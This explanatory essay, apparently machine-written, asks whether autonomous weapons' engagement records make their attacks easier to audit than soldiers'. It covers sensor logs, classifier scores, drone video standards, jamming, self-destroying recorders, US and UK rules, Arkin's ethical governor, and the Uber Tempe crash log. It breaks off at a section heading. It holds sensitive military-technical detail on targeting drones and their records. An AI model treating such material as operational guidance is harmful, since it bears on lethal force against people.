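# Do autonomous weapons' records make their killing easier to verify than soldiers' killing?

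## The claim that machines can be audited and soldiers cannot

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets itself. Armed forces already use such weapons. The Phalanx gun on American warships detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles and aircraft, and Israel's Harpy finds and destroys enemy radars. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), forces generally use such weapons against missiles, radars, warships and other plainly military objects, in places without civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC adds that these limits are loosening.

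Defenders of autonomous weapons usually argue that machines would behave better than soldiers because they do not panic, tire or take revenge. Some also argue that machines would leave better evidence. A machine can store what its sensors detected and what its software did with the data, and investigators can examine those records after an attack. A soldier who has shot someone has a memory of it, and perhaps a motive to distort it. On this view, autonomous weapons would make killing in war easier to verify.

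### Terms and rules

Remotely operated weapons, such as the Predator drone, fall outside the definition of autonomous weapons because a human commands each attack. But the US Department of Defense's definition, which *Meaningful human command* (2023) adopts, includes weapons that a human supervisor can override, as long as they can select and engage targets without further input after activation. Such supervision may give the human little control. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' independent expert on unlawful killing, pointed out in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) that robots often reach their decisions in nanoseconds, using information that the supervisor may have no practical way to see.

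An engagement is one attack on one target, from detection to the weapon's effect. The engagement record is everything stored about it: sensor data, the system's internal outputs, commands, times and the software version. An after-action audit is a later review of the engagement by the force itself or by outsiders. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a set of recommendations for national security agencies, gives a fair description of what such an audit should achieve. If a soldier uses an AI-enabled weapon and the result violates the law of war (the rules on conduct in armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law), an investigating body or military tribunal should be able to re-create what happened from audit trails and other documents. The recommendations describe the extra cost and labour of building in those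 trails as a necessary investment.

A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) wrote that the lawfulness of autonomous weapons depends mainly on three rules of attack. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require attackers to take all feasible steps to reduce the risk to civilians, such as watching the weapon and stopping it when circumstances change.

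These rules bind people. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a United States working paper for a meeting of government experts in Geneva, states that the law requires people to use a weapon in a discriminate and proportionate way, and has never required the weapon to determine for itself whether its target is a military objective. If that is right, an audit has to examine the commander who activated the machine and what that commander expected it to do, as well as the machine itself.

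### The digital trail

Heyns made the claim in one sentence. He wrote that robots "can be programmed to leave a digital trail", which "potentially allows better scrutiny ...", and he thought they could enhance accountability in that sense. The wording is guarded, since someone has to program the trail, its benefit is only potential, and the comparison is with the scrutiny soldiers often get now, which may be much less than they could get.

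Heyns listed the digital trail among the advantages of unmanned systems in general, including remotely operated drones. He turned to the reasons for moving from remote control to autonomy only in the next paragraph, where he listed speed and the ability to keep operating after communications fail. His case for the digital trail does not depend on the machine selecting its own targets.

Heyns also discussed recording in relation to responsibility. Robots have no moral agency, so nobody can hold one responsible in any recognisable way, and he feared that programmers, manufacturers, commanders and political leaders might each turn out to be the wrong party to blame. He suggested, among other things, that forces be required to install recording devices as a condition of using the weapons, and to review all footage whenever one killed, "regardless of the status of the individual killed". The last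 phrase matters because a weapon might misclassify a civilian as a fighter. If a force reviewed only the attacks it believed had killed civilians, it would miss that one, because the record would list the victim as a fighter. The condition supplies facts about an attack but doesn't settle who answers for it. Heyns had separate proposals for that, such as assigning responsibility in advance or splitting it between the candidates.

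In the same report, however, he called on all states to halt the testing, production, transfer, deployment and use of lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on an international framework, and he put the burden of proof on anyone who wished to deploy them. When states discussed his report, Brazil and France suggested moving the subject into treaty talks, according to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, an account by the disarmament group Article 36. The subject later moved into such talks.

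Heyns's predecessor, Philip Alston, made much the same point three years earlier, in his 2010 report to the United Nations. He wrote that machines "may increase military transparency and accountability" to the extent that they can record operations and monitor compliance with the law. But he called these advantages hypothetical and noted that actual designs might not include them. He also passed on a complaint from a 2008 Harvard meeting on robotic warfare that unmanned systems did not archive information, which let soldiers blame the machine and disclaim responsibility. Alston's answer was that unmanned weapons, whatever their degree of automation, must not hinder a state's investigation of wrongful conduct and should help it. Covering every unmanned weapon was sensible because experts classified the same weapons differently, as when Alston grouped the Harpy with drones whose targets humans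 choose and Heyns listed it as autonomous.

At least one later writer dropped the conditions. Akkus's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Weapon Systems Under International Law* (2020), counts among the benefits of autonomous weapons a "digital footprint" that people can use to track events and bring criminals to justice. Heyns had described a record that engineers could add, but Akkus treats it as something the weapon leaves by nature.

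### Robots as witnesses to soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes a related claim that is easy to confuse with the one about the digital trail. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives six reasons to think that robots could one day behave better in battle than soldiers. Five concern the robot's own conduct: it need not protect itself, it will have better sensors, it has no anger or fear, it need not force new information to fit old expectations, and it can combine more information faster. The other is that robots in a mixed team with soldiers could be capable of "independently and objectively monitoring ethical behavior" by all parties and reporting infractions, and that their mere presence might reduce the number of infractions. Arkin saw a need for such monitoring, since he also cites survey evidence that many soldiers would not report a comrade.

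Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, pictured robots as "objective, unblinking observers" that report unethical behaviour to command. They also warned that a squad might lose cohesion if a robot recorded and reported its members' every action.

The digital trail is a robot's record of its own attacks, whereas Arkin, like Lin and colleagues, has in mind a robot's record of other people's attacks. If their idea works, it weakens the contrast between auditable machines and unauditable soldiers, because a recording machine would make the soldiers beside it auditable too. The machine would not need a weapon or the ability to select targets, and a camera on a remotely driven vehicle might be enough. The observer that Lin and colleagues describe reports to the force itself, which falls short of public accountability.

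The two ideas are nonetheless connected by citation. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, a 2011 article by Marchant, Allenby, Arkin, Lin and others, repeated Arkin's reasons, including the one about monitoring, and Heyns cited that article for his recording condition.

### What "verification" can mean

Someone who says that a machine's attacks are easier to verify may mean that investigators can establish what the weapon did, whether the attack was right, or whether machines make mistakes more often than soldiers do. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another.

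On what the weapon did, the claim is at its strongest. The facts at issue are where the weapon was, what its sensors returned, how its software labelled the target and when it fired. A machine can store all of these with a precision that no recollection matches. This is the kind of verification that the tribunal in *Key Considerations* needs in order to re-create an event. (Engineers also use the word for tests before a weapon enters service, as the United States does when it describes "verification and validation" of hardware and software. Those tests bear on how a weapon tends to behave, and an audit still has to find out what it did on a particular day.)

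Whether an attack was right depends partly on facts outside the weapon. Heyns gives the example of a civilian holding a large piece of metal, whom a weapon would have to tell apart from a combatant in plain clothes. Suppose the weapon labels the civilian a combatant and fires. A complete record will contain the image, the label and the shot, all consistent with one another, and it may look just like the record of a correct engagement. To discover the mistake, an auditor needs ground truth, meaning what was actually at the target, established independently of the weapon's sensors. Such an attack is a wrongful engagement, which is an attack on a person or object that was not a lawful target, whatever the system detected. The term refers to a factual error and does not imply a finding of guilt.

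Settling the facts of a killing may not settle whether it was lawful. A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe observed that people judge proportionality by values and by their reading of a particular situation, rather than by numbers or technical indicators. Heyns similarly noted that a target's value keeps changing during a conflict. A log will not show how a commander weighed lives against military advantage unless somebody wrote that down.

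The comparison between machines and soldiers is about rates, and one good record is very little evidence of a rate. Heller (2023) argues that critics measure machines against an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and reasons calmly, whereas real soldiers suffer from bias, fear and fatigue. Because sensors and AI are improving so quickly, he thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do. He may well be right, but this is a forecast, and testing it requires a measure that applies to both machines and soldiers. Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, wrote that lawyers and engineers still had to establish the parameters for such a comparison.

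The obvious way to compare machines with soldiers is by the share of their engagements that are wrongful, in similar conditions. Uneven recording distorts this comparison because it can make the side with better records look worse. For example, if a force audited all 1,000 engagements by its autonomous weapons and found 20 wrongful ones, while complaints revealed 10 wrongful ones among 1,000 engagements by soldiers, the apparent rates would be 2 per cent and 1 per cent. But the soldiers may have made 50 such errors, 40 of which nobody noticed. The conditions also differ. If machines mostly fire at missiles over open sea, as the ICRC's account of present use suggests, a low error rate there does not show how they would perform in a town where soldiers are searching houses.

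### The tests a record must pass

An engagement record has to pass several tests before it fully supports the claim. The same tests apply to footage from a soldier's helmet or a drone crew's screens, so a machine has an advantage only where its record passes a test that such footage fails.

1. Did the weapon make a record? Alston's United Nations report is a warning against assuming so. American policy requires "traceable feedback on system status", according to the United States, but its stated purpose is to help operators make accurate judgements about the use of force, and live feedback need not leave anything in storage.

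2. Did the record survive? A weapon may be destroyed in its own attack, or never come back.

3. Can anyone interpret it? Marchant and colleagues note that teams write programs with millions of lines of code, and that no single member knows the whole. Stored outputs may reveal what the software computed without revealing why.

4. Does it match what was on the ground? The weapon's own sensors cannot settle this alone, for the reason that the civilian with the piece of metal illustrates.

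5. Does it settle whether the attack was lawful? The United States holds that investigators must judge decision-makers on the information available to them at the time. Much of that information may never have passed through the weapon.

6. Can an outsider see the record, and trust it? Alston found in 2010 that nobody outside could verify claims about who had died in American drone strikes in Pakistan, mainly because the US government would not disclose whom it had targeted and monitors could not reach the area. His United Nations report quotes the BBC's finding that drone attacks had killed more than 700 people in eighteen months, and that Pakistani or American authorities had positively identified the victims in fewer than a dozen instances.

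## What the weapon records and how much survives the attack

An engagement record can be a few lines of text or a hundred gigabytes of images, depending on what the weapon's engineers chose to store. A hypothetical engagement shows what a full record might contain.

A small armed drone takes off on a 20-minute flight over a village near a front line. Its commander has set it to attack people carrying shoulder-fired rocket launchers inside a marked area. A classifier, software that labels what the camera picks up, gives each label a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the commander has set the attack threshold at 0.90. After 9 minutes and 40 seconds, jamming cuts the radio link to the control station. A little over two minutes later, the camera picks up a man on a roof carrying a pipe. The classifier labels him as carrying a launcher, with a score of 0.94, and the drone fires a small missile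 at him.

The drone flies home with its memory intact. Its record might look like this:

| Layer | Entry in the invented record |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Every camera frame, 1920 by 1080 pixels, 30 frames a second |
| Processed images | The same frames, corrected for colour and shrunk to 960 by 540 pixels for the classifier |
| Detection | At 12:00, "person with launcher", score 0.94, with a box around the man |
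| Track | The same person over 90 frames (three seconds); 0.94 is the first score above 0.90 |
| Release rule | Attack a "person with launcher" inside the marked area at a score of 0.90 or more |
| Operator commands | Activation at 00:00; nothing after 09:40, when the link failed |
| Position and time | The drone's coordinates, height and heading, and the camera's direction, for every frame |
| Versions | Flight software 4.2, classifier 17 |

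Suppose the pipe was 40 pixels long and 3 wide in the raw frame, but only 20 long and about 1.5 wide in the smaller image that the classifier received. A person who enlarges the raw frame might notice that the object has no grip or sight, while a person who sees only the processed image might well classify the object as the machine did. An auditor therefore wants both images, the raw frame to see what the camera could resolve and the processed one to see what reached the classifier.

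The track links detections in successive frames to a single object. When two people cross paths, tracking software sometimes attaches the history of one to the other. If that had happened on the roof, the man in the last frame might not be the man in the first, and an auditor with only the final detection could not tell.

The operator's silence after 09:40 is ambiguous unless the record also shows whether the link was working. Otherwise, an operator who watched the attack and let it go ahead would leave the same gap in the record as one who had lost contact and could not have stopped it.

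Even the recorded position is an estimate. Jammers that cut a drone's radio link often also interfere with satellite navigation, and a false navigation signal can put the recorded coordinates far from the true ones. An analyst can sometimes correct the position if the images show a road junction or a building that is also on a map.

### Strike video already holds much of this

Drones flown by human crews already produce several of these layers. Altmann (2024) wrote in *Verification Is Possible* that armed forces record their remotely controlled attacks "as a matter of routine". NATO members have a common format for sharing such video, STANAG 4609 (a STANAG is a NATO standardisation agreement), which carries compressed video and data about it.

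For drones, those data usually follow ST 0601, a standard from the Motion Imagery Standards Board, an American body that sets formats for military video. The standard assigns a number to each kind of fact. Throughout the flight, the drone's computer repeatedly writes each fact's number, its length and the fact itself. These facts include the time, the aircraft's position and orientation, the camera's angle and field of view, the distance to the ground along the line of sight, and the coordinates at the centre of the picture.

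An analyst can use these records to work out which patch of ground a frame covers. If a drone is 300 metres above flat ground and its camera points 30 degrees below the horizontal, the centre of the picture is about 520 metres ahead. If the true angle was 29 degrees, the centre was about 541 metres ahead, and an error of 21 metres can be enough to mistake one house for the next.

A companion standard, ST 0903, has entries for objects that software detects in the video, including a confidence level for each. The format can therefore store a classifier's output alongside the video.

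Altmann proposes adding a good deal to the crew's side of the record. The control station would store the video and other data shown to the operator, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands received and issued, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The recording would run from just before target selection until shortly after the command to attack. A second recorder on the weapon would store events such as a missile launch, with their times. Altmann wants to prove that a human commanded each attack, so that states could check compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons. His proposal is a small problem for defenders of autonomy, because it is one of the most detailed designs for an engagement record and is meant for weapons that are not autonomous.

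Recording detections, scores and tracks does not require autonomy either. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls a weapon semi-autonomous if its software finds, identifies, tracks and prioritises possible targets but an operator selects which ones to attack. Such a weapon could store the same classifier output as the invented drone, plus the operator's choice.

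An autonomous weapon must have a release rule precise enough for a computer to carry out, and somebody has to set it before the attack. Soldiers and drone pilots have no written threshold for how sure they must be before firing. The United States made a related point in 2017, when it told other governments that weapons with autonomous targeting seem unusual in how far they let designers consider targeting issues during development. An auditor can read the rule, ask who chose the 0.90 threshold and why, and check whether the drone followed it. This advantage comes from autonomy, not just from recording. The rule is also easy to preserve, because the force can keep a copy at the control station before the drone takes off.

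### How large the record is

The size of the record matters mainly because of the radio link. At 12 bits per pixel, a 1920 by 1080 frame takes up about 3.1 MB. At 30 frames a second, the camera produces about 93 MB a second, or 112 GB over a 20-minute flight. A small solid-state drive can hold that, so a drone that comes home can bring all of it back.

Transmission is much harder. Suppose the link carries 4 megabits a second. The raw video is about 746 megabits a second, so the drone has to compress it by a factor of nearly 190 before sending it. The compressed video of the whole flight is 600 MB. Sending only the last ten seconds of raw video over the same link would take about 31 minutes, longer than the flight.

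The other layers are tiny by comparison. If the label, score, box, position and time take 200 bytes per frame, the log for the whole flight comes to about 7 MB. A designer short of bandwidth will be tempted to send the log without the pictures. In the invented engagement, that would preserve the mistaken label but lose the pixels that might show the mistake.

Compressed video takes less space to store, but it differs from the images that the classifier received. Common compression methods divide each frame into blocks, predict each block from its neighbours or from earlier frames, and store only a rough version of the difference between the prediction and the real picture. This discards fine detail and faint contrasts that a viewer is unlikely to miss. Most methods also reduce each brightness value from 12 bits to 8 or 10, and store colour at a lower resolution than brightness.

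A thin object on a distant roof is just the sort of detail that suffers. On many drones the classifier works on images taken straight from the camera, before compression, and the version that reaches the ground is a degraded copy. An auditor might look at a grey smear and conclude that no reasonable system could have called it a launcher, although the classifier had a sharper image. The error can also go the other way, if compression has smoothed away the open end of the pipe. (Where the classifier runs at the control station on video that the drone has sent, this problem disappears, because the compressed video is the classifier's actual input.)

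### What an exact replay needs

Replay means running the same software on the stored inputs to see whether it gives the same output. If the replay also gives 0.94, the auditor has good evidence that the stored score is genuine and that the software worked as built. If it gives 0.60, something is wrong with the record, the software or the replay.

An exact replay of the invented engagement needs the processed frames, or else the raw frames together with the program that processed them and its settings at the time. It also needs classifier 17, including the numerical weights it acquired in training, and a copy of flight software 4.2. The version numbers in the record are useless if nobody archived what they refer to. Forces can easily fail to archive old versions because they want to change weapon software quickly. The U.S. Department of Defense requires testers to confirm that a weapon's autonomy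 algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". An auditor who arrives three months after an attack may find every drone in the unit running a later version. If that version labels the pipe correctly, the auditor can't use it to find out why the earlier one didn't.

A tracker carries information forward from one frame to the next, so to replay its output at 12:00, the auditor also needs either the earlier frames or a copy of the tracker's memory at some earlier moment. The record should also list any frames the computer skipped because it was busy, since a replay on a faster machine would otherwise include them.

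Even with all of this, the numbers may not match exactly. Computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real processors keep far more digits, but chips that do thousands of additions in parallel may order them differently on different hardware, or even on different runs.

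These differences are usually tiny. They could plausibly take a score of 0.9000001 below 0.90, but not a score of 0.94. Replaying from compressed video is riskier because compression changes the picture itself, and only testing that classifier on that kind of image can show how far the score will move. A score of 0.88 from the compressed video would not show that the drone had broken its rule.

A perfect replay reproduces the drone's mistakes as faithfully as everything else. It would label the pipe a launcher again, with the same score.

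### When the weapon destroys its own recorder

Unlike the drones discussed so far, which return after an attack, a one-way attack drone carries its warhead into the target, and the explosion destroys the drone's memory.

Suppose the invented drone had been of this kind. The control station would have the release rule, the software version, the time of activation and 9 minutes and 40 seconds of compressed video. The man on the roof first appeared at 11:57, so the video would not show him. Investigators might not know that the drone had attacked anyone, since a drone that stops transmitting may have crashed, run out of power or been shot down. The force could honestly list it as lost, and the death would then be missing from any error rate the force calculated from its records. A soldier who had fired at the man and survived could at least answer questions afterwards.

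Jamming makes this problem worse because it is also one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy. When a force can't count on a radio link to a pilot, it has a reason to let the weapon decide, but the weapon then has no way to report its decision.

Some drones made in Ukraine are an intermediate case. By 2025, manufacturers there were equipping small attack drones with terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a target on the video and software steers the drone through the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the link. The U.S. Department of Defense would class this as semi-autonomous, because the operator has selected the target. That selection happens while the link is still working, so the control station can store the picture on which the pilot based it. If jamming then cuts the link, the station's record lacks only the final approach. That can still be a serious gap, because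 the software may drift from the marked truck to the car beside it. When a weapon selects its own target after losing the link, the station's record lacks the choice of target as well.

This does not apply to every autonomous weapon. Altmann thinks the strongest military motive for autonomy is probably faster reaction, and a weapon built to react quickly may not need to leave its base. The Phalanx gun, for example, stays on its ship when it fires at an incoming missile, so its recorder can be as large and well protected as the navy likes, and the data do not have to cross a jammed link. Records are therefore easiest to keep for defensive guns that shoot at missiles, where a mistake about a civilian is less likely, and hardest for cheap drones that hunt people and vehicles near the front. The claim that machines are easier to audit is weakest for these drones, where it matters most.

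### Ways of saving the record

The simplest remedy is to send the record before the attack. Altmann proposes this for remotely operated weapons that destroy themselves. The weapon would immediately send its pre-attack data to the control station, which would store them. He acknowledges that the rules for such weapons still need working out. The idea is sound for remotely operated weapons, because an operator needs a working link to send the attack command, but an autonomous drone may have no link when it is being jammed.

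A designer can reduce the amount of data a drone has to send. A patch of 200 by 200 pixels around the man, at 12 bits a pixel, is 60 kB. Sending it would take about an eighth of a second at 4 megabits a second, or 48 seconds over a weak backup link of 10 kilobits a second. A 200-byte summary with the label and score would take less than a fifth of a second even over the backup link. The drone could store both and send them in any brief gap in the jamming, but the radio signal may give away its position.

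The force could also forbid the drone to attack until the station confirms that it has received the drone's record. That would guarantee a record of every attack. But the man may have gone by then, and under continuous jamming the drone would never attack at all. The restriction would therefore remove much of the reason for making the drone autonomous.

A second drone could film the attack, store the video and fly home. Units in Ukraine already use reconnaissance drones to observe attacks. The second drone has a different view of the target and can stay to film the aftermath, which the attacking drone cannot do. However, it can record the attacking drone's score and threshold only if that drone transmits them.

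That may be possible over a short distance despite jamming. In open air, the power a receiver picks up falls with the square of the distance, so an observer 100 metres away receives a signal 10,000 times stronger than a station 10 kilometres away would. The observer is probably also closer to the jammer, which offsets some of this advantage. Every attack would also need a second aircraft, and a crew to fly it unless it too is autonomous. A force that is short of drones would therefore make fewer attacks.

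The third option is a recorder that survives the explosion. Airliners carry such recorders, but the armour makes them weigh several kilograms, more than many small attack drones can lift. A lighter capsule might drop away just before impact, but it would still take up weight that could have gone to explosive or battery, and somebody would have to find it, often on ground the enemy holds. The force would have to encrypt the contents, because an enemy who found the capsule first would otherwise have a sample of the drone's software outputs and perhaps some of its targeting rules. All this is hard to justify on a drone that costs several hundred dollars, though it might be reasonable on a cruise missile.

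Some drones in Ukraine avoid radio jamming by unreeling a thin optical fibre behind them, which carries video to the pilot until the moment of impact. The spool adds weight, and the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break. When the fibre works, the control station can keep nearly complete video of the attack and a human can choose the target, so the one-way drones with the best records may be ones that don't need autonomy.

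### What American and British rules require

A force will accept these burdens only if its commanders want the record or its rules demand one. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive contains little about such records. It requires a weapon's designers to choose technology and data that the relevant personnel can examine, audit and explain, to a degree that fits the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. The department also wants its AI to be "traceable", by which it means that personnel should understand the technology and how engineers developed it, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. A force could meet these requirements by thoroughly documenting how a classifier was developed, without recording what it did in a particular attack.

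The directive provides for collecting data after a weapon enters service. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation sets the standards for this, and the stated aim is to make sure that changes to the system have not weakened critical safety features. A sample of flights could be enough for that purpose. The directive does not expressly require anyone to store a record of each engagement or to make sure that one survives.

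A change in wording slightly weakens the case that American policy already requires an audit trail. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) called for "traceable feedback on system status", a phrase the United States quoted to other governments in 2017. The 2023 version of the directive calls for "transparent" feedback instead. Both clauses concern what the operator's screen shows during use, so the change may make little practical difference to an audit.

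The 2023 directive may soon change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the defense secretary to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. In July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. In a 2026 letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego raised concerns about a hasty revision and asked what would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited human judgment over the use of force.

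The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) sets Britain's rules for AI across the armed forces, including in weapons. It requires monitoring of a system's performance "at an appropriate rate", according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, which need not mean monitoring every engagement. The document's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not open to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for teams developing military AI.

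*The UK's AI Principles* concedes that some machine learning systems are difficult to explain fully, and says that the ministry must be able to audit "either the systems or their outputs" well enough to satisfy the people formally responsible for them. A force could read the "or" as permission to keep the outputs and discard the images. For the invented engagement, the auditor would then have a label, a score above the threshold and a shot, with nothing to suggest that anything had gone wrong.

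Bills in the U.S. Congress go further. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June, would require the Pentagon to ensure that autonomous weapons keep records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions. The records would have to be sufficient for a review after an engagement. They would cover most of the layers in the table and, unlike those under the British principle, would include the data behind the selection as well as the result.

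Less than a week later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would require weapons to keep records of target selection data and logic, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also set up a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The testing director would have to check that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds.

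An incident repository can be very useful for malfunctions that somebody notices. The pipe case would probably never be included, because the force would have listed the dead man as a fighter. Heyns's proposal to review the footage after every killing would catch at least some of the mistakes that go unnoticed.

Kelly's bill would require these records only "to the maximum extent practicable". That qualification changes very little for a ship's gun, but the maker of a small one-way drone could argue, perhaps rightly on each point, that a hardened recorder is too heavy, a second drone is too expensive, and jamming rules out transmission.

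## What the record says about why the weapon fired

Senator Kelly's bill would require autonomous weapons to keep a record of their decision logic. How much an auditor could learn from that record depends on the software. A program that follows written rules can store each rule it applied. A neural network, which most modern image classifiers use, turns pixels into a score through millions of multiplications and additions, and a complete list of those calculations would not explain the score.

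### Rules that an auditor can read

The best evidence that a weapon's record can contain readable reasons is a prototype that Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech built around 2009 and tested on a simulated unmanned aircraft. Arkin named it the ethical governor after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and it can block the attack.

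The governor's rules are either prohibitions or obligations. Each comes with its origin (the law of war or the orders for the mission), a description in plain English and a logical formula. For example, one prohibition protects cultural property, and its formula is true if the system has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. When the aircraft's controller proposes an attack, the governor goes through four steps:

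1. It turns the sensor data, mission orders and any outside intelligence into short statements, such as "target is inside the kill zone".
2. It compares the statements with every active prohibition, and blocks the attack if any of them applies.
3. It looks for an obligation that calls for the attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If there is none, it blocks the attack.
4. It takes the most effective weapon and searches for the release position that would do the least harm to civilians and buildings. If the harm is still too great for the military importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

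In one test, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The governor's statements described the target as a group of soldiers near a cultural landmark. The prohibition on attacking cultural property therefore applied. The governor blocked the attack and reported which rule had blocked it, giving an auditor a clear reason for the decision.

In another test, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejected release positions from which a 500-pound bomb would damage either building, and selected one that would spare both but might kill the people in the taxi. The blast distances and limits on acceptable harm were hypothetical. An auditor could still read from such a record what harm the software predicted and what limit it applied, whereas a soldier who fired in the same situation might never have put that choice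 into words.

The governor writes a new set of statements every time the controller proposes an attack, so a useful record would have to save each set before the next one replaces it.

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe a companion program that would have to explain both a robot's attacks and its refusals to attack. Before a mission, the operator would read every rule that could call for lethal force and tick a box to accept each one. They thought people could perhaps even inspect the robot's beliefs, but they assumed the robot stores its beliefs explicitly and left robots that learn out of the discussion.

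The governor applies its rules to labels from the perception software. For each object, it receives a class, such as "combatant", and a measure of certainty, which it compares with a threshold set before the mission. The design also calls for outside intelligence to refine the identification, but Arkin's group had not yet settled on a method. The group acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption of the work, though it believed engineers would eventually achieve it.

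Suppose the perception software mistakes farm workers in a field for soldiers, and no outside intelligence corrects it. The governor will start from two statements, that the target is a group of soldiers and that it is inside the kill zone. No prohibition applies and an obligation does, so the aircraft attacks. Each step follows correctly from the one before, but the first statement is false, as it would be for the man with the pipe. Missing data can also lead to an attack that should have been prohibited. If the cemetery had been missing from the aircraft's map, the governor would have allowed an attack on the funeral, and its record would not have shown that a statement was missing.

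### What a confidence score means

An auditor may not be able to spot such mistakes from the confidence score, because a score of 0.94 does not always mean a 94 per cent chance that the label is right. Training only pushes a classifier's scores towards 1 for examples of the target and towards 0 for everything else. Engineers can then calibrate the scores, adjusting them until about 94 per cent of the objects that score 0.94 in a test are targets. This calibration may fail when the weapon is used among a different mix of people from those in the test.

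Suppose a drone scans 1,000 people, 10 of whom carry rocket launchers. Its detector flags 95 per cent of the people with launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. On average, it will flag 9.5 of the 10 people with launchers and 19.8 of the other 990. If the drone attacked everyone it flagged, about 20 of its 29 targets would be people without launchers. The log could still accurately record each person's image, the label and score the detector assigned, and the time.

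False flags outnumber correct ones because the 2 per cent error rate applies to 99 times as many people as the 95 per cent detection rate. In a test on 500 people with launchers and 500 without, the same detector would produce 475 correct flags and 10 false ones, so 98 per cent of its flags would be right.

The same problem affects individual scores. Suppose the engineers calibrated the detector on that evenly divided group, so that a score of 0.94 there meant odds of about 16 to 1 that the person had a launcher. Among the 1,000 people, those without launchers outnumber those with them by 99 to 1. The drone would still log 0.94, but the odds would be 99 times lower, which is a chance of about 14 per cent, assuming that people with and without launchers look the same in both groups.

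An auditor therefore has to know how common launchers were where the commander sent the drone. If 300 of the 1,000 people had carried them, as might happen along a trench line, about 95 per cent of the flags would have been correct. The share of people carrying launchers does not come from the weapon, and the commander should have had some estimate of it before the attack.

An auditor can use a complete set of logs to estimate how many flags were wrong, which a single record does not allow. If the drone logged all 1,000 scans and the force had good intelligence that there were only about 10 launchers, the auditor could tell that at least 19 of the 29 flags were probably wrong, but not which ones. A force that kept only the records of attacks would not know how many people the drone had scanned.

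A soldier with the same error rates would be wrong just as often. The machine's advantage is that engineers can measure its error rates on thousands of images, whereas nobody is likely to have measured how often a particular soldier mistakes a tool for a weapon.

### What a perception log revealed in Tempe

A fatal road accident shows how much investigators can learn from a log of the labels that software assigns to what it detects. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the car to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct how its software had classified the woman. After the first radar detection, the labels came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

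| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
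| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car detected the woman more than five seconds before it hit her, but never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when predicting where she would go. It therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object that seemed to be standing still, although she was walking across the road.

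The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash, then held off braking for one second. Uber told investigators it had built in this delay because it was worried about false alarms. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the woman at about 39 miles an hour.

A record with only the last label, a bicycle in the car's lane, would have left out most of this. An auditor of a weapon needs the earlier labels for the same reason. If a target's label kept switching between "person with launcher" and "unknown" until one score happened to exceed the threshold, the attack deserves more suspicion than if the label had been steady.

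The car recorded no sensor or system failures. To understand the log, the investigators had to know how Uber designed the software, including the discarded positions and the one-second delay. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber supplied the data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of the events. Auditors of a weapon would need similar help from its manufacturer.

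Some of the most important evidence came from outside the self-driving software. A camera facing into the car showed that the operator had been looking down, and phone records showed that she had been streaming a television show. The camera would have worked just as well if she had been driving the car herself.

### Changing the input and running it again

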